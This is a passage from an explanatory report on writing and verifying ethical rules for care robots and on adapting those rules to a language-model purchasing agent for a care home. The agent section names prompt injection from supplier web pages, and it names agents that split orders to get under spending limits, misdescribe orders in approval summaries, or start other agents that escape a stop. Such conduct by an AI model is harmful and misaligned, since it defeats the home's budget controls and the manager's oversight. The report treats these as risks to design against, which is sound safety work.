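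| New and relevant, four agents | 12 | 4 |
| New and relevant, single prompt | 1 | 4 |

The two methods' coverage differed by only one requirement in each case, in opposite directions, so the trial gives no reason to prefer four agents for coverage. The four agents' main advantage was the 12 new requirements for the sign-language app. Both methods missed some of what one person had mentioned in half an hour, and Yamani and colleagues conclude that people need to review the drafts. The trial used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now several generations old, and a current model would probably find more.

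Feng and colleagues use a language model for a narrower task. People who write rules often leave out connections that seem obvious to them. Suppose one rule mutes the robot's notifications when its battery is low, and another sends the user a warning at the same moment. A checker that treats the two actions as unrelated labels misses the conflict.

The researchers had GPT-4 suggest such connections, used logic to filter out inconsistent suggestions, and asked the people who had written the rules to confirm the rest. In early experiments, the model suggested too many connections, and its confidence scores were close to arbitrary. Including examples in the prompt helped reduce the excess connections, and asking for a reason before the verdict made the answers more consistent. Five stakeholders without a technical background took part in the evaluation, and the process took one to three rounds.

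Models can also help people repair rules that conflict. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes a tool that explains each conflict in plain language and suggests two ways to resolve it. Two small groups of experts in fields such as law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes to repair sets of four rules that contained deliberate errors. Each group worked on one robot's rules with the tool, then on another robot's rules without it.

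With the tool, both groups repaired all four rules, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in the full 25. Without it, both ran out of time after repairing two. The average time per repair was 63% lower with the tool. The effect is large, but there were only two groups, and both used the tool first, so tiredness may have slowed them in the second task. Participants found the explanations helpful but had some trouble with incorrect syntax in the suggestions.

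The model's suggested repairs are a more serious risk. If a privacy rule conflicts with a safety rule, deleting either one resolves the conflict, and a participant with ten minutes left may accept whichever repair the model lists first. The order of the list has then determined which principle prevails, but the record will show that an ethicist approved it. A team could use the explanations freely but hide the suggested repairs until the participants have written down which principle should prevail.

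In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), stakeholders state their own requirements and the model helps them with the wording. This is a more modest role than in earlier studies, which mostly had models write requirements for others to validate. It suits a care home well. A resident who says "I don't like it behind me" has identified a hazard, and a model can help turn her remark into a rule about which direction the robot may approach from. Someone still has to read the rule back to her and ask whether it is what she meant.

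### Whether rules can capture moral judgement

Many philosophers would object to this enterprise because they doubt that moral judgement can be reduced to rules. However many defeaters a team writes, a case will arise that nobody thought of. Townsend and colleagues take the objection seriously in their account of the five stages. They cite the philosopher John Horty, who doubts that anyone could formulate a rule with all its exceptions, let alone learn it or reason with it, and Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. The number of possible cases supports the objection, since a robot with 10 yes-or-no measures can face 1,024 combinations of them, and one with 20 can face more than a million.

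Townsend and colleagues reply that they never meant to reduce judgement to rules. They describe their process as specification, which means working out what a principle requires in a particular setting. This is "never mechanical", in their words, and may lead people to revise the original principle. For example, a team may start by assuming that privacy means nobody sees the user undressed, but decide after arguing about the curtain rule that it means she controls who sees her. The team would then have to reconsider other rules, such as the one about who may watch the video of her fall.

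They also do not expect discussion to settle every conflict, since it can reveal that people disagree more deeply than they thought. They claim only that an open process makes the result more legitimate. This is fair, because a robot without a written rule about curtains still does something when the user asks, and whoever programmed it has then made that choice alone.

The reply is convincing about how people write the rule, but less so about how the robot applies it in the bedroom. Suppose the user is undressed and wants the curtains open because she has dropped her hearing aid and needs light to find it. A carer would switch on the lamp. The robot can only open the curtains or keep them closed, and both are poor responses. The participants made all their judgements months earlier, so nobody exercises judgement when the robot has to act.

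A team can reduce this problem by letting the robot pass unforeseen cases to a person. For instance, if the user repeats a request the robot has refused, the robot calls a carer and reports the request. The robot can also log every use of a defeater, so the team learns which clauses cause trouble.

The team also has to decide when to stop adding defeaters. Townsend and colleagues would stop when further refinement no longer increases anyone's confidence in the rule, but a group can also reach that point because it is tired. Calinescu and colleagues list formal stopping criteria as an unsolved problem. Until these exist, a team could stop when two sessions in a row, each with new participants, raise no new high-severity concerns. It should reopen the rule after any incident in which the robot followed it but a carer would have acted differently.

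## Checking the rules and building them into the agent

Rules that each look sensible can fail when a robot has to follow them together. Calinescu and colleagues show this with ALMI, a prototype home-care robot that uses a commercial mobile robot with an arm. ALMI helps the user cook a simple pasta dish and calls emergency support if she falls or there is a fire.

Once stakeholders have chosen principles and proxies, as they did for the dressing robot, they can write rules such as these three.

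| Rule | In plain words | In the rule language |
|---|---|---|
| Mealtime | At mealtimes, tell the user within 10 minutes. If she is busy, remind her later. | when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater |
| Smoke | When the smoke alarm goes off, call emergency support within 2 minutes. | when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes |
| Fall | When the user is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes. | when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes |
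| Fall, defeater | If she does not assent, do not call for 4 minutes. | unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes |

A capital letter marks an event, which happens at a particular moment, and a small letter marks a measure, which the robot can read whenever it needs to.

### A fall and a fire

If the user falls and refuses a call, the fall rule bans calls from minute 0, when the robot finds her, through minute 4. If the smoke alarm goes off at minute *a*, the smoke rule requires a call between *a* and *a* + 2. The robot cannot obey both rules if that whole period lies inside the ban, which happens for any alarm from minute 0 to minute 2. If the alarm goes off at minute 1, for example, the robot has to call by minute 3 but may not call until after minute 4.

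The paper's table of rules gives the length of the ban as four minutes, but its explanation of the conflict gives three. With a three-minute ban, only alarms up to minute 1 cause the conflict. The explanation also includes alarms at any time in the three minutes after the fall, which is too broad for either ban. An alarm at minute 2.5 sets a deadline at minute 4.5, and by then both bans have ended.

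The alarm can also come before the fall. If it goes off 90 seconds earlier and the robot has not yet called, only 30 seconds remain to make the call when the ban begins. A ban of three or four minutes therefore also causes a conflict for any alarm in the two minutes before the fall, unless the robot has already called. An alarm and a fall close together are quite plausible for a robot that helps with cooking, because a user who falls in the kitchen may leave a pan on the stove.

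A robot can also obey both rules and behave badly. If the alarm sounds 2.5 minutes into the four-minute ban, the robot waits another minute and a half before telling anyone about the smoke. A checker that looks only for contradictions would not detect this problem.

### A user who cannot answer

The fall rule's other fault is that it prevents the robot from helping an unconscious user. This is an example of over-restriction, where rules keep a robot from doing part of its job. The published repair applies the ban only to responsive users.

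According to Calinescu and colleagues, under the original rule there is no possible sequence of events in which the robot calls for an unresponsive person. Strictly speaking, the ban ends after four minutes, so a call at minute 5 would break no rule, though no rule requires it either. The team therefore has to state the robot's purpose precisely before a tool can check it, because the original rule allows the robot to call eventually but not within four minutes.

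Other faults can be found by adding up the time limits in the rules. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one rule makes a robot call support within 10 minutes of a user's fall, and another makes it leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. The robot therefore leaves at most 25 minutes after the fall, although its designers want it to stay with the user for at least 30.

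### Shortening the ban or giving the alarm priority

To resolve the conflict with the smoke alarm, Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the four-minute ban to one minute. The alternative is to keep the ban at four minutes and let a smoke alarm override the refusal. In the rule language, the override would be a second defeater, "unless smokeAlarmActive then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes". It would need a new measure, because defeaters test measures and the smoke alarm is currently defined as an event.

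The table shows whether the robot can obey both rules when a responsive user refuses a call.

| When the alarm goes off | Four-minute ban | Three-minute ban | One-minute ban | Four-minute ban with alarm defeater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 minutes before the fall, no call yet | No | No | No | Yes |
| Less than 1 minute before the fall, no call yet | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Up to 1 minute after the fall | No | No | Yes | No |
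| 1 to 2 minutes after the fall | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| More than 2 minutes after the fall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The defeater fails for alarms that start after the fall because, in the language Feng and colleagues define, the robot checks a rule's conditions only once, when an event triggers the rule. If no alarm is sounding when the robot finds the user, the ban lasts the full four minutes, even if an alarm starts during that time.

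The one-minute ban fails when the alarm comes well before the fall. If the robot has 30 seconds left to report the smoke, a 60-second ban is still too long. A robot that always reports smoke in under a minute avoids the problem, but the smoke rule allows two minutes.

The alarm defeater respects the user's autonomy better than the one-minute ban does, even though it is incomplete as a technical repair. The ban weakens her refusal after every fall, although very few falls coincide with a fire, because no rule stops the robot from calling against her wishes after the first minute. The defeater leaves her refusal intact unless there is smoke. In that case the decision is not hers alone, because a fire may also endanger her neighbours.

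Calinescu and colleagues add something similar when they describe how to build the rules into ALMI. A guardrail, a check that runs while the robot works, blocks the emergency call unless the user assents, but a higher-priority trigger such as a smoke alarm overrides the guardrail. This would work whether the alarm came before or after the fall, and it makes the shorter ban unnecessary. The priority should also be in the written rules, where a checker can examine it. Their description of the guardrail also leaves out the test of responsiveness, so a robot built exactly as described would again leave an unconscious user without help.

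Neither repair covers a user who refuses help and then loses consciousness two minutes later, as can happen after a head injury. The robot has already read her answer, and no rule makes it ask again. A team could have the robot repeat the check every minute while she is on the floor. Each refusal would ban calls for one more minute, unless a smoke alarm overrode the ban. The ban would then end if she lost consciousness or changed her mind.

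This version needs checking too. If the user is unconscious at first, the robot has four minutes to call. If she regains consciousness before it calls and refuses at every check until the deadline, the robot again has two rules it cannot both obey. Another clause could cancel the earlier duty to call once she is able to refuse.

### Checking rules in pairs

An engineer can find these faults by hand when there are only three rules. A fuller set for ALMI has 39 rules, which makes 741 possible pairs, so researchers have built software to check them.

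One kind uses process algebra, a notation for describing which sequences of events a system allows. The method appears in Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*. The software turns each rule into a process, and a special event called a "tock" marks the passage of one unit of time. To compare two rules, it does the following:

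1. It runs the two processes side by side and lets a shared event happen only when both allow it.
2. It gives both rules the same value for each measure, such as the temperature.
3. It searches for a point where nothing more can happen, or where time can pass but no event can occur.

If the search finds such a point, the rules conflict, and the software prints the sequence of events that led there.

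In one worked example, a firefighting drone must fly home within a minute when its battery is critical and the temperature is below 25°C, but it may not fly home for five minutes after it sounds its alarm. The software found that if the alarm sounds 13 seconds after the battery warning, the drone reaches the one-minute deadline 47 seconds later and can't obey both rules. The drone could have flown home during those 13 seconds, but the rules did not require it to, so this counts as a conflict. By the same standard, ALMI's smoke rule still conflicts with the published repair of the fall rule when the alarm goes off 90 seconds before the fall.

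Only rules that share an event can conflict in this way. ALMI's mealtime rule shares no events with the other two, so only one pair needs checking. Getir Yaman and colleagues expect most agents to have tens of rules, not hundreds, so checking every pair should remain practical.

### Checking the whole set

Some faults involve more than two rules, so comparing rules two at a time would not reveal them. For example, one rule requires a dressing robot to signal at once when the user asks it to open the curtains, unless she is undressed. Another requires it to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. A third requires it to open them within 30 minutes unless she is undressed, but the first two together make this rule redundant.

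Feng and colleagues instead use satisfiability checking, which tests whether any sequence of events can meet all of a set of conditions. Their software translates the rules into logic and runs a different check for each kind of fault.

| Fault | Question | Answer that reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that always conflicts | Can this rule ever apply while the robot obeys all the rules? | No |
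| A conflict in some situations | Can the robot obey every rule so far and then have no way to continue obeying them? | Yes |
| Over-restriction | Can the robot fulfil its purpose while obeying all the rules? | No |
| Insufficiency | Can a particular harm occur while the robot obeys all the rules? | Yes |
| Redundancy | Can the robot break this rule while obeying all the others? | No |

ALMI's fall and smoke rules conflict only in some situations. The situation where the user refuses help and then loses consciousness is a case of insufficiency, but the software can find it only if somebody has described that harm.

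Feng and colleagues explain in their work with language models that a team should resolve conflicts before looking for over-restriction or insufficiency, because those two checks cover only sequences in which the robot obeys every rule. If a fall followed by a fire always forces the robot to break a rule, the checks miss that combination and any harm in it.

The two kinds of checker also treat responses without a time limit differently. Process algebra allows the response to come at any time, whereas satisfiability checking requires it at once. ALMI's mealtime rule contains one such response, "RemindLater", so the team should add a limit before relying on either result. A limit would also prevent the robot from postponing lunch indefinitely for a user who forgets to eat.

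Feng and colleagues tested satisfiability checking on 233 rules from nine projects, including ALMI. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers had written the rules and reviewed them by hand, but the software still found 20 conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restriction and 38 of insufficiency. These add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62. Each project took less than a minute to analyse.

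Each project had between 15 and 42 measures, and each conflict depended on only two or three of them, which helps explain why people had missed the conflicts. Another six warnings of insufficiency were false because the descriptions of the harm were too general. The participants mostly fixed faults by adding a rule (60% of the changes) or refining one (23%).

In ALMI's 39 rules, the software found three conflicts and one insufficiency, but no over-restriction. That may be because the rules differed from those in the later example, or because nobody had described rescuing an unconscious user as one of the robot's purposes. The method misses one class of conflicts, so a set of rules may contain conflicts even when the software finds none. All the participants were co-authors of the paper, though those who wrote the rules worked separately from those who developed the software.

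### Understanding the results

A conflict report is only useful if the lawyer or nurse who wrote the rules can understand it. The first version of the satisfiability software printed the value of every measure at each moment. For ALMI's fall-and-fire conflict, this meant 15 values, of which only three mattered. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that shows only those three. When a rule set is insufficient, this version also lists the rules that mention the relevant events.

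A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer tried both versions on faults from four projects. All four participants worked faster with the new version, taking on average 43% less time to understand and resolve a conflict and 52% less for an insufficiency. The list of related rules helped when it was short, but with nine rules on it, participants were almost back to reading the whole set.

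The comparison is weaker than these percentages suggest. The doctor, using the old version, resolved ALMI's conflict faster than either of the two people who used the new one, so differences between people may matter as much as the software. The new version also completes rules as the user types, which saves time regardless of what the report looks like. Kolyakov and colleagues measured speed but not whether the repairs were good, and someone could resolve ALMI's conflict quickly but badly by deleting the user's right to refuse.

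### Conditions that are a matter of degree

ALMI's measure of assent is either true or false, but a user on the floor may groan, say "maybe later" or ask for her daughter. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose using fuzzy logic for such conditions, so that a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. They apply it to the curtain rule, which depends on whether the user is dressed and whether she is highly distressed.

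To decide whether she is dressed, the robot adds up scores for her clothes. She counts as dressed if the total is at least 0.8, so a top (0.4) and trousers (0.5) are enough together, and a nightgown (0.8) is enough by itself. To measure distress, the robot grades her age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. Each combination of grades indicates low, medium or high distress, worth 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The robot averages these values, weighting each by how well the worst-fitting reading matches its combination.

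In the example, the user is undressed, but the robot opens the curtains because her distress score of 0.635 exceeds the threshold of 0.6. Assadi and Inverardi describe this score as high distress, but under their formula it appears closer to medium. If only medium and high distress contribute, medium has 55% of the weight (0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635). A threshold of 0.65, halfway between the two levels, would keep the curtains closed.

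Fuzzy logic therefore makes the word "highly" precise enough to compute, but somebody has to choose the threshold, which determines whether privacy or relief from distress takes priority. Assadi and Inverardi illustrate the method but don't test it on users, so nobody knows how well the scores match what people feel. A fever or a brisk walk could also raise several of the readings in a calm user.

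For ALMI, the team should base the threshold on the consequences of a mistake. A user wrongly treated as unresponsive gets an unwanted visit, but she may die if the robot mistakes her groan for a refusal. This is a good reason to count a doubtful answer as no answer. However, a user whose speech is slurred after a stroke could then never refuse, so ALMI should also accept a refusal by button or gesture.

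### Verifying the design

An engineer can design a robot that breaks the rules even when the rules are consistent. Verification at this stage compares a model of the robot's control software with each rule. Getir Yaman and colleagues start from a diagram of the robot's states and the events that move it between them. Software translates the diagram into process algebra and searches for a sequence of events that the design allows but the rule forbids. The comparison ignores events that the rule does not mention, so the robot can do other things in the meantime.

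Calinescu and colleagues describe an ALMI design in which the engineers had accidentally given the robot's current task priority over an emergency. Checking the design against the original fall rule produced this sequence, in which each tock stands for a minute.

| Minutes after the robot detects the fall | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before 0 | The robot tells the user that it is mealtime and starts fetching ingredients |
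| 0 | The robot detects the user on the floor |
| 3 | The robot abandons the ingredients |
| 5 | The user assents, and the robot calls emergency support |

The call comes a minute too late. If the robot abandoned the ingredients at once and the remaining steps still took two minutes, it would call at minute 2. The engineers therefore have to change the design so that a fall interrupts any task that can safely wait.

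Verification can also reveal a problem with a rule rather than with the design. In the drone example, the drone might sound its alarm, run low on battery and fly home within five minutes, which one rule forbids. Obeying that rule could make the drone run out of power in the air, so the rule probably needs an exception.

Verification also depends on when the time limit starts. ALMI's four minutes run from the moment it detects the user on the floor, so if she falls in the bedroom while the robot is in the kitchen, she could lie there for half an hour before the rule applies. The team needs a separate requirement for how quickly the robot detects a fall, and has to test detection with real sensors.

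The model may also have too many states for the software to examine. Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest mathematical proof, simulation and testing as alternatives.

*Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt, 2024) presents a single environment for writing rules, comparing them and verifying a design, so teams do not have to assemble these tools themselves. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) provides a tutorial that applies the whole process to a dressing robot.

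### Enforcing the rules while the robot works

Runtime enforcement uses a separate component that watches the working robot and changes its actions to keep them within the rules. This component resembles the independent monitor that BS 8611 suggests. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues built one, SLEEC@run.time, in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026). SLEEC@run.time repeats four steps, shown here as they might work for ALMI.

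1. **Monitor:** collect sensor readings and convert them into the conditions in the rules, such as "the user is on the floor" and "the user is responsive".
2. **Analyse:** determine which rules and which of their clauses apply.
3. **Plan:** select the resulting obligations, such as calling emergency support.
4. **Execute:** turn the obligations into tasks and send them to the robot's own control software, which puts them ahead of its other plans.

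The rules are in a separate file, which the team can replace while the robot is running. If ALMI's user decides that she always wants help after a fall, the team can change that rule without touching the rest of the software. The change could also introduce a new conflict, so the team should run the checkers before every update.

De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for people with diabetes. Three cover the start of a training session, when a patient may want the door closed for privacy even though the room is too warm. Two cover exercise and encouragement, one covers requests for a patient's data, and three cover food and meals. One food rule requires the robot to refuse snacks between meals unless the patient's glucose is low.

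Four academics reviewed the rules in interviews and generally found them clear and correct. Their suggestions led to the clauses about the warm room and a new rule on encouraging a patient who complains of being tired. They disagreed about whether withholding data without consent protects the patient's autonomy or simply follows the law. All four had published on this kind of rule and worked in fields related to computer science. No patients or nurses took part, and a nurse might have noticed a problem with the mealtime rule.

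Under that rule, the robot reminds a patient who is not ready to eat. It has three "unless" clauses:

- unless she is asleep, in which case it wakes her gently
- unless she is in REM sleep, in which case it leaves her asleep and informs a nurse
- unless she is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), in which case it alerts a nurse.

In SLEEC@run.time, an "unless" clause takes effect only if the conditions of all the earlier "unless" clauses are also true. A patient who is awake and at risk of hypoglycaemia therefore gets only a reminder to eat. In ALMI's rule language, the last clause whose condition is true takes priority even if the earlier conditions are false, so the robot would alert a nurse for the same patient. A team that moves rules from one system to the other has to check every rule with more than one "unless".

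### Tests of SLEEC@run.time

De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 simulated tests with random combinations of conditions, and the system chose the expected obligation every time, which is strong evidence that the software carries out the rules as written. But the expected answers relied on the same reading of "unless", so the tests could not reveal the problem with the patient at risk of hypoglycaemia. To find it, somebody would have to write down what a good nurse would do in each case and compare the robot's choices with that.

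The tests used a small wheeled robot with simulated sensor readings, connected over Wi-Fi to a computer that ran the enforcement software. After a change in conditions, the obligation took an average of 76.1 milliseconds to reach the robot, and at most 104 milliseconds. The component that handles analysis and planning accounted for 43.6 milliseconds of the average, including only 1.68 milliseconds to evaluate the rules.

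This delay is negligible for ALMI, which has at least two minutes to make a call. It matters more for movement, because the care-home robot from the stop requirement, travelling at 0.8 metres per second, would cover about 6 centimetres in 76 milliseconds before it began to brake. Its stop button should therefore act on the brakes directly.

The delay also grows with the number of rules. In 5,500 further tests on artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses, doubling the number of clauses roughly quadrupled the evaluation time. Sets with about 300 clauses generally took less than 300 milliseconds. A set about the size of the largest real one in the comparison, for a self-driving car, took 15 milliseconds.

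De Sanctis and colleagues also tried one of the nine rules on ARI, a humanoid robot. The rule covers a patient who has stopped exercising. Depending on the conditions, ARI correctly showed an exercise or asked the patient how she wanted to continue. This confirms that the enforcement software can control a real robot, but testing one rule gives little evidence of how all nine would work together over a day on a ward.

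The ARI version does not yet implement time limits, which all three of ALMI's rules need. The rule format has delays and deadlines, but no direct way to write a temporary ban such as "do not call for one minute". To use SLEEC@run.time for ALMI, a team would have to add both features.

The team would also have to plan for a lost connection. In the tests, the enforcement software ran on a separate computer. An ALMI that reached such a computer over the home's Wi-Fi would have no rule enforcement if the router failed. The software should run on the robot itself, at least for the fall and smoke rules.

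Finally, the 76 milliseconds cover only the time until the robot receives the obligation. De Sanctis and colleagues note that before acting, a robot has to reach a state in which it can safely change tasks, and that could take much longer if ALMI is carrying a jar of sauce across the kitchen. The same kind of delay made the emergency call late in the ALMI design. The team should therefore time the whole response, from the user reaching the floor to the emergency service's phone ringing, and repeat the test while the robot is busy with each of its other tasks.

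## Applying the principles to software agents built on language models

The care home that runs the robot also has to buy gloves, food and bed linen. Its manager could hand that work to a language-model agent, which is software that uses a large language model to decide what steps to take and which tools to use. The agent would read stock lists, search suppliers' websites, write emails and make payments.

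BS 8611 was written for physical robots, so a team assessing this agent has to adapt the standard's table of hazards. Deception, loss of privacy and over-dependence apply with little change. The agent could also cause physical harm. Residents who have trouble swallowing need a thickener in their drinks, and if the agent switches to a cheaper product that thickens less, someone may choke.

### Tools, instructions and suppliers

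The team could write a one- or two-page list of everything the robot can sense or do, and every SLEEC rule depended on that list. A language-model agent may have only four tools, but if one is a web browser, it can open an account, post a review or accept a contract. Even without a payment tool, it could buy things by emailing the usual wholesaler and asking for 40 boxes on the home's account. The team should therefore start from the effects it wants to control, such as committing the home's money, and trace every tool and account the agent could use to cause them.

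Instructions are also less precise than SLEEC rules. "Don't spend too much on gloves" specifies no amount or time period, so the model has to supply both. Text from outsiders reaches the model in the same form as the manager's instructions, so the model might follow a sentence on a supplier's web page that tells purchasing agents to choose the premium range. Security specialists call this prompt injection. By contrast, the robot's medicine drawer opens only for a carer's badge, whatever a visitor says to the robot.

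The robot had one manufacturer, but for the purchasing agent, one company trains the model, another builds the agent around it, several more run the tools, and the home writes the instructions. If the first company replaces the model, the agent may behave differently even though nobody at the home has changed anything. The contract should state who tests a new version of the model before the agent uses it.

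Several agents may also work at once, with one checking the stock, another comparing prices and a third placing orders. Even if each follows its instructions, the home can end up with twice the linen it needs.

### Official guidance on agents

According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, the OECD's February 2026 working paper compares definitions of agents against six elements of the OECD's definition of an AI system, including objectives, outputs and autonomy. The purchasing assistant's objective is to keep the home supplied within its budget. Its outputs are orders and emails, and its autonomy covers whatever it does between human approvals.

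According to a summary, the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes two terms that people often use interchangeably. An AI agent acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed. "Agentic AI" generally means several co-ordinated agents that split up a task and pursue complex goals over long periods with minimal supervision. For example, one model that finds and orders gloves is an AI agent, while separate agents for stock, prices and orders make up an agentic system. PPC Land points out that the difference affects who is liable and how people organise oversight.

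The paper sets no requirements. The OECD describes it as an overview and says that a better understanding of real-world use is needed to decide where safeguards and standards would be most effective. Its main consequence for a designer is indirect, because the five OECD principles, including the clause on override, apply to an agent if it is an AI system.

Singapore offers more practical advice. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed a framework for agentic AI that the country's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched in Davos on 22 January 2026. The ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the first in the world with a comprehensive guide for enterprises. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists its four steps:

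1. Assess the risks and set limits on the agent's powers.
2. Make people accountable at critical points.
3. Apply technical controls throughout the agent's life cycle.
4. Help end-users act responsibly, through transparency and training.

The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains. The framework also covers organisations that use somebody else's agent, so it would also apply to a care home in Singapore that bought its assistant ready-made.

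The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, it asks industry how agents differ from other software and which identity and access management standards might need adapting. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, one aim of the proposed project is to have logs that trace an action to the agent that took it, and from there to the person who delegated the permission. The project would adapt existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a program use part of an account without knowing the owner's password.

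The United Nations has so far provided evidence instead of rules. Its scientific panel on AI, made up of 40 experts, has no regulatory role, according to UNRIC's *AI explained*. The panel warned in its preliminary report of July 2026 that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (UN, 2026).

Several official bodies now define agents, and the research paper *Mind the Gap* (2026) checks how technically accurate their definitions are. It covers the OECD, NIST, Singapore, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, and the governments of New Zealand and New South Wales. A company that sells one assistant in several of these places should compare the definitions before assuming that the same guidance applies everywhere.

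### A purchasing assistant from principle to requirement

Suppose the assistant places about 60 orders a week. The team puts three components between the model and the outside world: a payment service that holds the bank details, a mail gateway that sends every message, and a log that the model cannot edit. The browser can read web pages but cannot submit forms, because submitting a form could let the agent accept a contract without using the payment service or the gateway. The figures are illustrative.

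UNESCO's paragraph 36 allows people to hand over control in limited contexts, and a spending limit is one way to define such a context. A limit of £500 per order is too weak by itself, because the assistant could split a £1,200 purchase into three orders of £400. A weekly limit of £1,500 helps, but if the week restarts at midnight on Sunday, the assistant could spend £3,000 in ten minutes, half before midnight and half after. The limit should therefore apply to any seven consecutive days. It should also count the full cost of a contract, since a two-year contract for floor mats at £40 a month commits the home to £960.

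Agents that share a budget can overspend it even if each checks the balance first. If £400 remains and two agents check the balance before either orders £300 of linen, both find enough money and together they overspend by £200. To prevent this, the payment service has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step. A tester can set the balance to £1,500 and send 50 simultaneous requests for £100 each, of which exactly 15 should succeed.

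Under UNESCO's paragraph 26, a person makes the final decision where the effects are irreversible or hard to reverse. The team can write a list of such orders, covering purchases that the supplier will not cancel free of charge within 24 hours, contracts longer than a month, and payments to new bank accounts. The model should not choose which orders qualify, because its output would then determine when a person checks its work. If 12 of the 60 weekly orders are on the list, the manager confirms only those and has time to read them properly. Confirming all 60 would look stricter but could encourage automation bias. Fintech News Singapore reports that IMDA names this risk for agents that have performed reliably in the past.

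The content of an approval request matters as much as how often the manager receives one. A summary written by the model might describe an order for ten times the usual quantity as the "usual glove order". The confirmation screen should therefore show the supplier, quantity, price and cancellation terms taken directly from the order. Her approval covers only those details, so the assistant must ask again if the price rises from £380 to £410 before payment.

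Under the OECD's clause 1.3(ii), the supplier's sales clerk who answers the assistant's emails should know that she is dealing with AI, even though she is not a user of the system. The mail gateway can add a sentence to every message saying that the sender is an AI system acting for the home and giving the manager's telephone number. If the model had to write that sentence, it might leave it out late in a long exchange.

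Suppliers should also learn as little as possible about residents. An order for incontinence pads needs a size and a quantity, but no name. The gateway could block any message that contains a resident's name, though it would miss descriptions such as "the lady in room 12". It is safer not to give the assistant access to care records.

The OECD's traceability clause and NIST's project support the same log design. Each agent has its own identity, because if three agents share a password, nobody can find out which one ordered the wrong gloves. The log also keeps the model's explanations separate from the record of what the payment service and mail gateway did, since a model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice. To test the log, someone from outside the project picks 30 orders at random and tries to trace each one to the person who delegated the task.

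A robot is in one place and has brakes to stop it, but the assistant may have started other agents or scheduled a task that will restart it tomorrow morning. The stop mechanism should therefore act on the payment service and the gateway, which every agent has to use. The mechanism cannot recall a lorry that has already left the warehouse, so somebody also has to deal with the open orders.

The complete requirement might read as follows:

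> The payment service refuses any order that commits the home to more than £500, or that would bring the assistant's total commitments over any seven consecutive days above £1,500. It pays for an order on the confirmation list only if a named manager approved that exact order in the past 30 minutes. The mail gateway labels every message to a supplier as coming from an AI system and adds a person's contact details. For each order, the log records the agent, the person who delegated the task, any approval, and the data sent and received. Within 1 second of a stop, the payment service and the gateway refuse all requests from the assistant and from any agent it has started, until a manager restores access. Within 1 minute, the manager receives a list of open orders and the deadline for cancelling each.

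### Guidance inside the model and controls outside it

Every part of that requirement holds even if the model ignores its instructions. However, a payment service cannot check whether a cheaper thickener is safe, and a mail gateway cannot check whether a polite email is misleading. The team depends on the model's training and guidance to make these judgements.

AI developers now publish documents describing the behaviour they are aiming for. OpenAI updated its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model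 Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

These values are about as general as the OECD's, but some detailed provisions come close to design requirements. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) picks out several in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Models should support attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down. They should not get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step, which matters for an assistant that can start other agents. They should treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test.

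OpenAI also moved the Spec's principle on controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, which users cannot change, to the user level, where they can explicitly override it. A manager in a hurry could therefore tell the assistant to stop mentioning side effects. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an assessment that it makes no functional difference. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give models and readers little guidance on hard cases. The same applies to examples in the home's own instructions. One in which the assistant declines to buy a sports car is less useful than one in which gloves run out on a Saturday and the only supplier with stock refuses cancellations.

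Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for its models ranks human control above finishing a task. THE Journal reported that month that the draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. A purchasing agent that followed this rule would leave the home short of linen for a day rather than split an order to stay under the limit. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

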